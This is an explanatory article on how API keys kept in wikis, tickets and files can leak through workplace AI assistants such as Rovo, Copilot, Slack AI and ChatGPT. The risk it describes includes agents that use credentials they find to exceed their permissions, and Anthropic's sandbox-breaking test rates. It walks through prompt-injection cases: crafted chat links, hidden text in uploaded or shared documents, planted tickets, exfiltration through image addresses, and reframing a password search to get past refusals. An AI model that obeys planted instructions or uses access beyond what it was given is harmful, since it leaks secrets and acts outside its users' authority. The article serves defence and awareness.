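# Keeping API keys stored in a wiki from leaking through an AI assistant with workspace connectors

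## API keys, workplace assistants and planted instructions

A workplace AI assistant, such as Atlassian's Rovo or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a language model product that searches a company's content, answers questions about it and often uses tools for tasks such as opening tickets or sending messages. Companies give these assistants read access to wikis, ticket systems, file stores and email, where employees have been leaving passwords and keys for years. An outsider who gets text into the assistant's input can sometimes extract a key. A flaw in Rovo that became public in July 2026 meant that one click on a crafted link could send a private API key from Confluence, Atlassian's wiki, to an outsider.

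### What an API key is and where people leave it

An API key is a string of characters that one program sends to another to get access. (API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service that accepts requests from other programs.) A web shop sends its key to the payment company with every request, and the payment company's servers use the key to find the shop's account before carrying out the request. Because no person is involved, there is usually no second step such as a code on a phone. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* classes these keys as "bearer credentials", meaning that whoever holds one can use it. A thief who copies a key for a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, can reach everything that account can reach unless the owner has restricted what the key works for. Security teams use the word secret for API keys,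 passwords, access tokens and anything else that grants access to a system.

Keys end up in documentation because the people who read it need them. The survey in *Pushed by Accident* (2022) asked 109 developers who else had access to the secrets in their projects, and about 70 percent of the answers on teammates were yes. The developers shared service passwords, API keys and tokens more often than personal keys. A team that shares a key needs somewhere to put it, and the wiki page that explains the system is the obvious place. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding exposed secrets, says that secrets in Confluence appear in configuration guides with real values, architecture diagrams that include a database login, and onboarding pages with working credentials for new colleagues. Engineers are tempted to put keys in runbooks too, the step-by-step instructions they follow when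 a system fails, because a command copied from the page works only if it includes the real key.

Keys get into tickets in a different way. A key is sent with each request, so it also appears in logs and in the command that a developer copies when the request fails. In *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, a study of public issue reports on GitHub, Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give the typical case of someone who pastes the failing call, key included, to ask for help. They also surveyed 50 practitioners about the causes. Twenty named a lack of awareness, and eleven named urgency or time pressure. The respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from online communities, so the proportions are rough. None of the 50 used an automated tool to look for secrets in issue reports, and 14 said they notice a secret only when somebody points it out.

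Intruders have long known that company wikis contain credentials. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists testing and development credentials among the things companies keep in Confluence, and records that the hacking group LAPSUS$ searched Confluence and the ticket system Jira for high-privilege accounts. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes an intrusion at the internet company Cloudflare. After a breach at a supplier, Cloudflare staff failed to replace one token and three service account credentials because they mistakenly believed these were unused. The intruder used them to enter the company's wiki, searched it for words such as "secret", "client-secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages.

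That intruder first had to get inside, but an assistant already has access, so an outsider only needs to influence how the assistant uses it.

### One question on its way through the assistant

A connector lets an assistant read from, and sometimes write to, another application. Rovo has connectors for more than 50 applications. Suppose an engineer asks Rovo how to set up the payments test environment, and the answer is on a Confluence page that also contains a working API key.

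Atlassian has published the steps for handling such a question. A language model first rewrites it, adding details such as the engineer's organisation and location. The search system runs the rewritten query with a filter that removes every item the engineer lacks permission to see. Ranking models sort the remaining items, and the software then checks permissions again, this time against the application each item came from. It splits the remaining documents into passages, ranks those, and passes the best ones to the language model with each page's title and address, so that the answer can cite its sources.

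The model receives one long text, called its context, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, the engineer's question, the conversation so far and the retrieved passages. If one of those passages contains the key, the key is in the context too. According to Atlassian's *Rovo is designed for transparency*, the retrieved material can include wiki pages, tickets, documents from connected applications, uploaded files and web search results. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured output that names a tool and what to pass to it. Ordinary software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. According to Atlassian, Rovo's tools have included one that searches company and web data and one that reads the contents of web addresses.

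Rovo Chat's design has changed in a way that matters for leaks. In an earlier version, subagents each worked in their own context and passed summaries to a coordinating model, which, according to Atlassian, never saw the raw results. The current version uses Atlassian's "Long Horizon" engine, in which one model holds context across all the connected tools. This improves answers that draw on several applications, but it also means that a stranger's ticket and an internal wiki page can now appear in the same context.

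According to Atlassian's *Third-party connectors*, Rovo shows each user only the data that user may see, and Microsoft describes the same rule for Copilot. An assistant may therefore be able to read everything its user can access across all connectors. That is often more than the user realises because, according to GitGuardian, access to Confluence pages is frequently broad by default.

To handle the engineer's question, the assistant used an index, a searchable copy of content that the software makes in advance and stores with permission settings. The alternative is a runtime fetch, in which the assistant reads from the connected application when the user asks, with that user's own access. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes both. Synced connectors copy items into Microsoft's index, each with its access list, and periodically pick up changes. Federated connectors query the source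 live without copying anything. Rovo's method varies by application. It indexes most or all of the content in Google Drive and Slack, indexes material from the design tool Figma when somebody links to it from Confluence or Jira, and queries Gmail and Outlook Mail live.

For a stored key, the two methods differ mainly in timing. An index can still hold a key that has been deleted from the page until the next update, while a runtime fetch returns the page's current contents. Both methods put the text in the model's context.

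### Why text on a page can work as a command

Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that they follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches the model, including the writer of a page the assistant retrieves.

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. Parameterised queries solved this by having the programmer send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no way to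 enforce this separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text is instructions or data.

Vendors mark which parts of the context come from the user and which from a tool, and training is meant to make the model obey the user's text and treat the tool's as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on those labels to tell the sources apart. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested it on text whose style and label disagreed. Text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label registered mostly as user text, in one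 model at about 88 percent user and 9 percent tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack success rate was 2 percent where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

Training has still helped somewhat. In another test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands to upload a file of secrets succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one model, and 26 percent of the time against the remaining one. In June 2025, Willison had written that a simple attack of this kind had a "very good chance" of working. But low success rates for known phrasings don't guarantee that a model will resist whatever an attacker writes.

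Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text arrives through the user's own channel, typically because the user typed it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and instead leaves text, known as planted instructions, in a document, ticket, email or web page that the assistant will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that it tries to make a model break its maker's rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. For stored keys, the indirect form is the main concern because it works even when every employee is honest.

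### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this the "confused deputy" problem decades before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics on how customers used the programming language. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

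Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing records without already having it.

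An assistant is the same kind of deputy, because it works with an employee's authority but may act on text from a customer who has none. David C draws this parallel but argues that, while engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make the trick rarer and less damaging. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant that reads customers' tickets with an employee's full access breaks this rule.

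### Three conditions for theft

Willison reduces the danger to a combination of capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- a way to communicate outward that can carry the data to the attacker.

If an assistant meets all of these conditions, a single planted text can make it steal data. This kind of theft fails when any one condition is missing, although other damage remains possible. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, widens the last condition to any lasting action, since planted instructions can also make an assistant change records inside the company.

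Connectors tend to meet these conditions one at a time, without anyone deciding to combine them. An email connector brings in private correspondence and, because anyone can write to the inbox, untrusted content. If it can send mail, it can also send data out. PromptArmor's example combines a connector that reads Confluence with one that reads and answers customer tickets in Zendesk, a support system. If Confluence contains the payments page described earlier, with its API key, an attacker can steal the key as follows.

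A customer files a ticket about a failed payment, with planted instructions further down to look up the payments setup page and include its contents in the reply. A support worker asks the assistant to deal with the ticket. The assistant opens it, and the permission check passes because reading tickets is the support worker's job. The model follows the planted instructions and calls the search tool. The filter compares the setup page's access list with the support worker's account and lets the page through because everyone in the company may read it. The second check, against Confluence itself, also passes. The passage with the key enters the model's context. The model then calls the tool that posts replies, Zendesk confirms that the support worker may answer this ticket, and the customer receives the key.

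Each check worked correctly, but it covered only whether the support worker had permission for one item, such as the ticket, the page or the reply. No check covered whether the person receiving the page's contents was allowed to see them, because ordinary access control decides who may open an item and does not track where its text goes afterwards.

Removing the reply tool would not necessarily stop a key from leaking, since tools that vendors describe as read-only can also send data. PromptArmor points out that a lookup on an outside service transmits the query. If the model has put the key in the query, whoever runs the service can read it in the server's log, even if the service returns nothing useful. Loading an image from an attacker's web address can leak the key in the same way, as can a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found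 such leaks since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route outward, which stops the theft but leaves the model as open to planted instructions as before.

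## How a key was taken from a Confluence page through Rovo

The Rovo flaw that became public in July 2026 needed only a click on a link, whereas the attacker in the support-ticket example had to wait until an employee asked the assistant to deal with the ticket. A researcher with the username loacker reported the flaw to Atlassian in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, submitted on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The flaw's name comes from *RovoBlast* (2026), a longer account by Varonis, the data security company behind the report. According to *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026), Dolev Taler and Mark Vaitsman presented the findings at that hacker conference. The two written accounts agree on how the attacker's text got into Rovo but describe different ways of getting the data out.

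### How the link worked

Web addresses often end in parameters, which are named values that the browser sends to the site. Rovo's chat page accepted a parameter named rovoChatPrompt and put its value into the chat. A help desk could use this to make a link that opens Rovo with a common question already entered. But anyone can write such a link, and Rovo ran the text in it as a question from the user.

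The attack also relied on the employee being logged in to Atlassian, as many people are throughout the working day. The browser already held the session, so the attacker needed no password. The attacker also did not need to know which company the employee worked for. Rovo's chat addresses can include an organisation's ID, but Varonis found that if the link had no ID, Atlassian's site sent the user to their default organisation. The same link could therefore have worked on employees of many companies.

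Rovo showed no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not mark the conversation as started by a link. The obvious check is to put the link's text in the box and wait for the user to press send. That would have stopped the one-click version, though an employee in a hurry might still send a long block of text without reading it. Ignoring instructions in links altogether would be safer, but the help desk would lose its shortcut.

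The text came in through the chat and counted as the user's, so even a model that perfectly followed the labels on its context would have obeyed it. RovoBlast falls somewhere between direct and indirect prompt injection because the text arrived as the user's input, but the user was the victim and had not written it.

### From the wiki page to the attacker's server

The attacker used text to instruct Rovo to find certain content that the user could open, such as a Confluence page containing a secret. Because Rovo searched for the key, the attacker did not need to know where it was, or to break in and search the wiki as the Cloudflare intruder did.

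This step worked only if the key was on a page the employee had permission to read. Rovo's permission checks passed, as in the support-ticket example. A stricter access list would have stopped the theft if the employee who clicked didn't need the key, but not if the attacker had reached an engineer who did. Removing the key from the page would have stopped the theft whoever clicked. Varonis advises customers to keep Rovo from accessing areas such as legal, HR, finance and incident response. That is sensible for confidential documents, but many keys are in setup guides and other engineering pages, which Rovo could still read.

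To get the key out, loacker's version asked Rovo for help identifying a picture and never asked it to send anything. Rovo had to put the retrieved content into the picture's web address and then look at the picture. The address pointed to the attacker's server, so the request for the picture delivered the key.

loacker credits this indirect wording with getting past the model's guardrails, the measures meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Varonis reports that in most cases Rovo needed little or no such persuasion, and that one click was usually enough. On either account, the model's own judgement was a poor obstacle. A check in ordinary software would have been more dependable: before Rovo opens an address, compare it with a destination allow-list, a fixed list of the only addresses to which its tools may send requests. The attacker's server would not have been on the list, however harmless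 the picture seemed to the model.

Varonis describes a different way for data to leave, through a built-in tool called ResearchAgent. The tool researches questions on the open web and can move through arbitrary sites in several steps without the user's involvement. Under the attacker's instructions, it could collect internal data and send it to an outside site in a single run, which gave the interface few chances to warn the user or interrupt. It is unclear from either account whether ResearchAgent also fetched loacker's picture, so a customer could not have assumed that switching it off would block both routes.

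### What the demonstrations took

The evidence that a key was taken is a video loacker attached to the report, which shows the attacker extracting a private API key from a Confluence page. The written steps for reproducing the flaw send out only the user's email address. Atlassian accepted the report and paid for it, so there is little doubt that the method worked.

loacker also reports success with data in Jira and with data that Rovo could reach through the SharePoint and Outlook connectors. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* lists three demonstrations by the Varonis team, which took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data. The Outlook result therefore rests on the Bugcrowd report alone. It matters because it shows that runtime fetch, which Rovo uses for Outlook mail, gave no protection.

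Varonis's longer list of what Rovo could read is weaker evidence than the demonstrations. The researchers got the list by asking Rovo, and its answer included Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files and archives. A model's description of its own access can be wrong, and what Rovo can read depends on which connectors a company has set up.

### Eight months from report to fix

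loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025. On 6 January 2026, 63 days later, the report received a P2 rating, the second-highest on Bugcrowd's five-level scale, and a $6,000 reward. The fix followed on 8 July 2026, 246 days after the report.

The method was public for much of that time. In January 2026, Varonis described Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that also delivered instructions through a parameter in a link. Anyone who read about it could have tried the same method on other assistants, and Rovo remained vulnerable to it for about six more months.

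Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. loacker then confirmed that crafted links no longer ran the attacker's instructions. As of 8 August, the security news site The Hacker News could find no entry for the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue that companies use to track vulnerabilities. A security team relying on that catalogue would have found nothing there to make it check Rovo.

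Unlike most vendors on Willison's list, Atlassian stopped links from putting an attacker's text in front of the model. The Bugcrowd record mentions no change to what Rovo could send out. Blocking links is not enough, because an attacker can also plant instructions in a document.

### Instructions in an uploaded file

The attack in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* used a document. PromptArmor reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, while the link flaw was still open, and published it on 5 August.

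In the published example, an employee asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets and uploads a backlog-management guide of the kind people find online, which contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the employee asked, and then follows the hidden instructions. It adds the text of tickets and pages to the end of an attacker's web address and uses its page-opening tool to visit that address. The attacker's server logs the request, including the added text. Rovo does not ask for approval before visiting the address, and an employee who returns to the chat later sees the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

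PromptArmor says the instructions could also come from a support ticket, a web page or a connected application, but it demonstrated only the upload. The demonstration took tickets and documents and did not involve a key, but a key on one of those pages would have leaked with the rest of the text.

Some months earlier, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, an article on the Atlassian Community user forum, had answered "No". Its author, a forum "Community Champion" who does not appear to be an Atlassian employee, argues that Rovo handles a file's contents as data, that those contents cannot override the system's instructions, and that AI features cannot bypass permissions. PromptArmor's result contradicts the claim about data, since Rovo followed instructions in the file. It does not contradict the claim about permissions, but permissions did not protect the victim, who was allowed to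 read everything that Rovo sent.

PromptArmor traces the leak to the page-opening tool, which accepted addresses that the model had composed. Such an address can contain anything in the model's context, including a key. In ordinary use, addresses come from the user or from search results. If the tool had opened only complete addresses that the employee had typed or a search had returned, it would not have opened the one that leaked the key.

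Administrators could turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, but according to PromptArmor this left in place the tool that opens search results, and the attack still worked. The Hacker News notes that this finding comes from PromptArmor alone and does not treat it as independently reproduced. Still, it is a good reason to ask a vendor exactly which tools a switch removes, since "search" and "open a page" can be separate tools even if users think of them as one feature.

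PromptArmor says the key could also leak through images that Rovo displays in its answers, but does not show a complete attack that works this way. When an employee's browser loads an image, the request leaves from the employee's computer and may pass through the company's web filter. The request for a page that Rovo opens with its own tool presumably comes from Atlassian's servers, so the company's filter cannot inspect it.

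### Atlassian's response

Atlassian thanked PromptArmor on 25 May and assigned a case number. PromptArmor asked again on 4 June and 29 July but received no further answer. It published 74 days after its report, stating that Rovo was still vulnerable. The link flaw had been repaired four weeks earlier, so if PromptArmor was right, that repair had not fixed the problem with the file.

In August, Atlassian told SecurityWeek that a user must supply Rovo with the untrusted content, and compared the attack to phishing. It recommended that customers verify that content comes from a trusted source and said it was working on "additional solutions", but it named no fix for the file route. The advice on checking sources is hard to follow because employees don't see instructions hidden in a file, and support staff routinely read text from people they can't vouch for.

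Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, a help page for administrators, describes a "Web access" switch that controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and a "Web search" switch that can be turned on only if web access is on. Going by this description, turning off web access should disable the tool that PromptArmor exploited. But Atlassian does not say when it introduced the switch or whether it covers addresses that the model composes, and it warns that tools in connected applications may remain available. Until somebody confirms that the switch stops the attack, a company should test it before relying on it.

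### Whether the file attack was "zero-click"

PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click", a term that normally describes attacks in which the victim does nothing. The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to expose Rovo to the file and make a request, but it accepts the narrower claim that sending the data out needs no separate approval. The objection is correct for the published example, in which an employee finds a file, uploads it and types a question. That employee does more than the victim of RovoBlast, who only clicked.

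The number of actions is a poor measure of the danger, though. Companies train their staff to be suspicious of links, so some of the people who received a RovoBlast link would have left it alone. But uploading a guide and asking for help with tickets is ordinary use of the product. If the instructions arrived in a support ticket, as PromptArmor says they could, the employee would only need to ask Rovo about the ticket. A company would learn more about its exposure by listing who can write text that Rovo reads during normal work.

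### Who was exposed

Neither attack bypassed Atlassian's access controls, so both could take only data that the victim had permission to read. The more an ordinary account can open, the less this limit protects the company. An attacker could also send the RovoBlast link to hundreds of employees, and only one of them needed access to the right page. According to The Hacker News, Rovo is on by default for applications on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, so a company could be exposed without having decided to adopt an assistant. Varonis complains that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo, although Atlassian lets administrators deactivate the AI features.

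OffSeq's later report, *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), summarises a Reddit post from September whose author describes running code in the Rovo sessions of other users and other companies. The summary is machine-generated and the claim is unconfirmed, but if it is correct, even the limit on permissions would no longer apply.

Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor reports an attack on a real organisation, but The Hacker News cautions that this does not establish that nobody used the methods. Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack. In Varonis's account, Rovo acted under the employee's name and its actions blended in with normal use, and in PromptArmor's example the chat looked normal afterwards. Atlassian's fix did not disable keys that had already leaked, so a key copied through a RovoBlast link before 8 July 2026 still works unless it has expired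 or its owner has revoked it.

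## Other ways an assistant can leak a stored key

Atlassian has closed the link route that RovoBlast used. A key in a company's documentation can still leak if a chat message, shared document or customer's ticket contains planted instructions. It can also leak without them when an intruder asks the assistant for passwords, an employee pastes an answer in the wrong place, or an agent finds the key and uses it.

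### A message in a public Slack channel

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how a workspace user could steal an API key from a private channel they had no permission to open.

In the demonstration, an employee saves a note containing an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts a message there that mentions the key by name and contains instructions for the model. Later, the employee asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both the employee's note and the attacker's message and adds them to the model's context. The model follows the attacker's instructions and replies with what looks like an error message and a link for logging in again. The link points to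 the attacker's server and contains the key in its address, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker.

The attacker needs to know what an employee is likely to ask, so that the planted message comes up in the search, but doesn't need to know the key or where the employee keeps it. PromptArmor suspected that an attacker might not even have to name a particular key, because the employee's question also brought up other messages about API keys.

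Checking the answer's sources would not have helped the employee, because Slack AI cited only the employee's own note. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either. In a second test, PromptArmor got Slack AI to show a phishing link to someone who asked about a colleague's messages, and this time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were largely a matter of chance. An investigator who relied on them might never find the source of the instructions.

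PromptArmor reported the attack on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that members of a workspace can search and read every public channel, including those they have not joined, and called this "intended behavior". That is a fair description of public channels, and a company that wants a searchable record of its work would not want Slack to change it. But public search explains only how the attacker's message got into the context. Slack did not address how the key was taken from a private channel or how it leaked through a link. Slack seems to have mistaken the demonstration for a search that turned up information somebody had already made public.

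After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack announced that it had deployed a patch. It said the attack required an account in the same workspace and very specific circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not say what the patch changed, so customers could not tell whether it had changed how links work or had only blocked this version of the attack.

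Attackers were also becoming less dependent on having an account. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and Google Drive documents as well as messages. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that hidden text in a PDF would work just as well once an employee downloaded the file and uploaded it to Slack. Anyone could create such a file. PromptArmor advised administrators to stop Slack AI from reading files until Slack fixed the problem.

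### A document shared from outside

A year later, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity used a document to steal API keys through ChatGPT. They named the attack AgentFlayer and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT connectors to other applications, including Google Drive. Google Drive lets people share documents with anyone whose email address they know, so an attacker can give ChatGPT access to a document without the victim uploading anything. The researchers' document looked like meeting notes but contained instructions in tiny white type. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise the meeting, ChatGPT opens the document and follows the hidden instructions instead. It searches the victim's Drive for API keys and adds them to the web address of an image. When the chat loads the image, the request sends the keys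 to the attacker.

OpenAI had tried to prevent leaks through images by having ChatGPT check each image's address before displaying it. The researchers got past the check by hosting their image on Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service that the check accepted. Anyone can rent space there and log requests for their own files, so the researchers could read the keys in their log. A list of trusted addresses therefore protects a key only if attackers can't rent space at any of them.

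OpenAI blocked the technique the researchers had used to extract data soon after they reported the attack. Like most of the fixes on Willison's list, this one did not address what else the model might do on a stranger's instructions.

An image address can hold only a little text, so AgentFlayer could not extract whole documents, such as contracts. But many API keys are only a few dozen characters long and would fit.

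### Tickets from customers

Support systems take in text from strangers, and many also send text back. In June 2025, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks used this to attack a company's Jira data through Atlassian's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Atlassian's server lets assistants from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude, read and change material in Jira and Confluence.

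In Cato's demonstration, an outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product. A support engineer asks Claude to deal with the ticket, and Claude reads it through the MCP server with the engineer's permissions. Claude then follows the instructions, collects internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider never connects to the MCP server and needs only an account for filing tickets. Cato was concerned with internal data in general, but a key in that data would have leaked the same way.

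A destination allow-list would not have stopped this leak, because Claude wrote the data to the company's own ticket system, where the outsider picked it up. Cato advised companies to block MCP calls that create, add or edit content, or to set alerts for them. Blocking all such calls would make the assistant much less useful to a help desk, because it could no longer update tickets.

Cato's result also makes PromptArmor's Confluence and Zendesk example more believable. PromptArmor reports no test of the example, but it has the same structure as the attack Cato carried out. The main difference is that its two connectors come from different companies. Atlassian has no control over what a Zendesk connector may post, and Zendesk cannot know that a paragraph in a reply came from a restricted wiki page, so only the customer who combines the connectors can notice the problem.

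Support tickets and email are the obvious examples, but PromptArmor's audit of common connectors shows how many other applications take in text from outside:

- Calendars bring in the titles and descriptions of invitations, and the assistant may be able to answer them or change events.
- Slack can include channels that a company shares with other organisations.
- Code repositories contain issue reports, review comments and files from outside contributors.
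- Customer databases take in web forms, survey answers and emails that the software turns into support cases.

Calendar invitations are an easily overlooked way for a key to leak. An outsider can send one without anyone's approval, and the assistant reads it when an employee asks what is on today. If the assistant can also edit the event's description, outside guests may be able to read anything it writes there, including a key.

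PromptArmor also warns that an assistant may meet some of the conditions for theft before anybody adds a connector. Built-in web browsing lets it read strangers' text and send requests out. Connecting the company's wiki then adds the last condition, access to private data. An administrator who reviews only the wiki connector would see a tool that reads internal pages written by colleagues, and would have little reason to object.

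### Someone who simply asks for passwords

An intruder already using an employee's account can ask the assistant for a stored key directly, without planting instructions. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) describes doing this with the Copilot agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for sharing files and internal web pages. Jack Barradell-Johns works for Pen Test Partners, a British company that clients hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses.

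Such testers had long searched SharePoint by hand for words like "password". This was slow and risked detection. Some companies watch for suspicious searches, the account's owner may notice unfamiliar files in the "recent files" list, and colleagues may see an unexpected name in a file's access history. Searching is also easier with a project's internal name, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

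An agent removes much of this trouble. When a company licenses Microsoft 365 Copilot, each SharePoint site gets an agent by default that can answer questions about the site's contents, including the text of its files. Barradell-Johns found that companies often did not know they had these agents. The agents sometimes refused requests that looked malicious, but the testers had the most success when they presented a search for passwords as part of a security clean-up. A security team might well send the same request for honest reasons, so refusing it outright would block useful work.

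In one engagement, the testers found an encrypted spreadsheet of very sensitive information next to a text file with a name like "Passwords.txt". SharePoint blocked them from opening or downloading the text file, so they asked the agent for it. The agent printed the contents, including the passwords that opened the spreadsheet. The account had a "Restricted View" right, which is meant to let people read a file in the browser without downloading it, so this was not a clear bypass of permissions. But every way of opening this file in the browser was blocked, and the agent exposed passwords that the testers could not get through SharePoint directly.

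Reading files through the agent also left fewer visible traces. In a test environment, a file that Barradell-Johns opened directly showed a recent view, but a file that the agent read did not. Microsoft provides administrators with tools that record who uses the agents and which files the agents read. But even at mature organisations, the testers found nobody monitoring the agents for malicious use, only for spending.

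Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) objects that the test reveals nothing new about poorly protected SharePoint sites, and that an attacker must first sign in to the account of an employee with a Copilot licence. A post on Microsoft's community forum, *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*, adds that the test assumes poor administration and a failure to use available protective tools.

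These objections are largely right about the cause, since the passwords were in a text file and the agent did not put them there, but they are less convincing about the consequences. The intruder in Cloudflare's wiki had to guess search terms and open pages one by one, whereas an agent can read a site's files and explain which system each password belongs to. That saves time for an intruder who may be locked out at any moment. The point about signing in also does not apply to a dishonest employee, who already has an account and may have access to far more pages than the job requires.

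To counter this kind of leak, a company can remove the key from the wiki, restrict what the account can open, or monitor what people ask the agents for. Training the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help, because the model is doing what its user asks. Limiting outgoing requests doesn't help either, because the intruder reads the key on the screen.

### An answer that an employee pastes elsewhere

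An honest employee can leak a key in much the same way without noticing. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant how to call the payments service, and the wiki page has an example command containing a working key. To be helpful, the assistant includes the whole command in its answer, with the key. When the command fails, the engineer copies it into a supplier's support form or a public issue report, as the developers in the study by Ahmed and colleagues did with their own failing calls.

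The assistant makes this accident more likely in one respect, because its answer may leave out what someone would see on opening the wiki page, such as its title, its surroundings and any warning that it is for internal use.

No published case seems to trace a leaked key to an assistant's answer in this way, so its frequency is unknown. The nearest evidence concerns whole files. The forum poster who plays down the Copilot test argues that administrators should worry more about employees who take files from SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft's file store) and upload them to ChatGPT. Any key in those files then goes to another company's servers, where the employer's permissions and logs don't cover it.

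An assistant can also retain a key after reading it. PromptArmor points out that features such as memories and projects can carry sensitive material from one session into future ones. A key could therefore come up again even after someone has deleted it from the wiki. Copies in saved conversations are harder to find than the original page, so the safe course is to replace the key as well as delete the text.

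### An agent that uses a key it finds

An agent is an assistant that works through a task in several steps and chooses its own tool calls. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to restart a failed payments job, but the agent's account lacks permission. If the job's runbook contains an administrator's key and the agent can run commands, it can put the key into a command and restart the job.

The agent in this example used access that nobody meant to give it, even though nobody attacked the company and the key may have gone only to the service it belongs to. The service's log lists the restart under the administrator's key, which will puzzle anyone who investigates. The key is also probably now in the record of the agent's commands.

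Anthropic tests its models for behaviour close to this. It deliberately weakened a sandbox (a closed environment that keeps a program from touching anything outside) so that a model could get past its limits, then counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5.

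The results matter beyond the few organisations with access to Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

The drop from 39 percent is good evidence that a developer can make this behaviour much rarer. The drop had already begun with the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox significantly less often than Mythos 5. It also reports that training accidentally encouraged a related habit. Some of the training tasks in which Mythos 5.1 operated a computer rewarded it for guessing credentials, and it then behaved similarly in tasks outside that training. Anthropic checked all the training tasks of this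 type and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

The 3.1 percent figure does not measure the chance that an office assistant will misuse a key. It counts files as well as credentials, so the share for credentials alone may be smaller. The scenarios also gave the model an opening that a well-run system should not have. Anthropic said in September that its alignment tests mostly examine the model itself, not products such as Claude Cowork, its assistant for office tasks. A product can add approval steps or remove tools, and an assistant that can only search and answer cannot use a key to log in anywhere. The figure also covers only one company's models, while many office assistants run on others.

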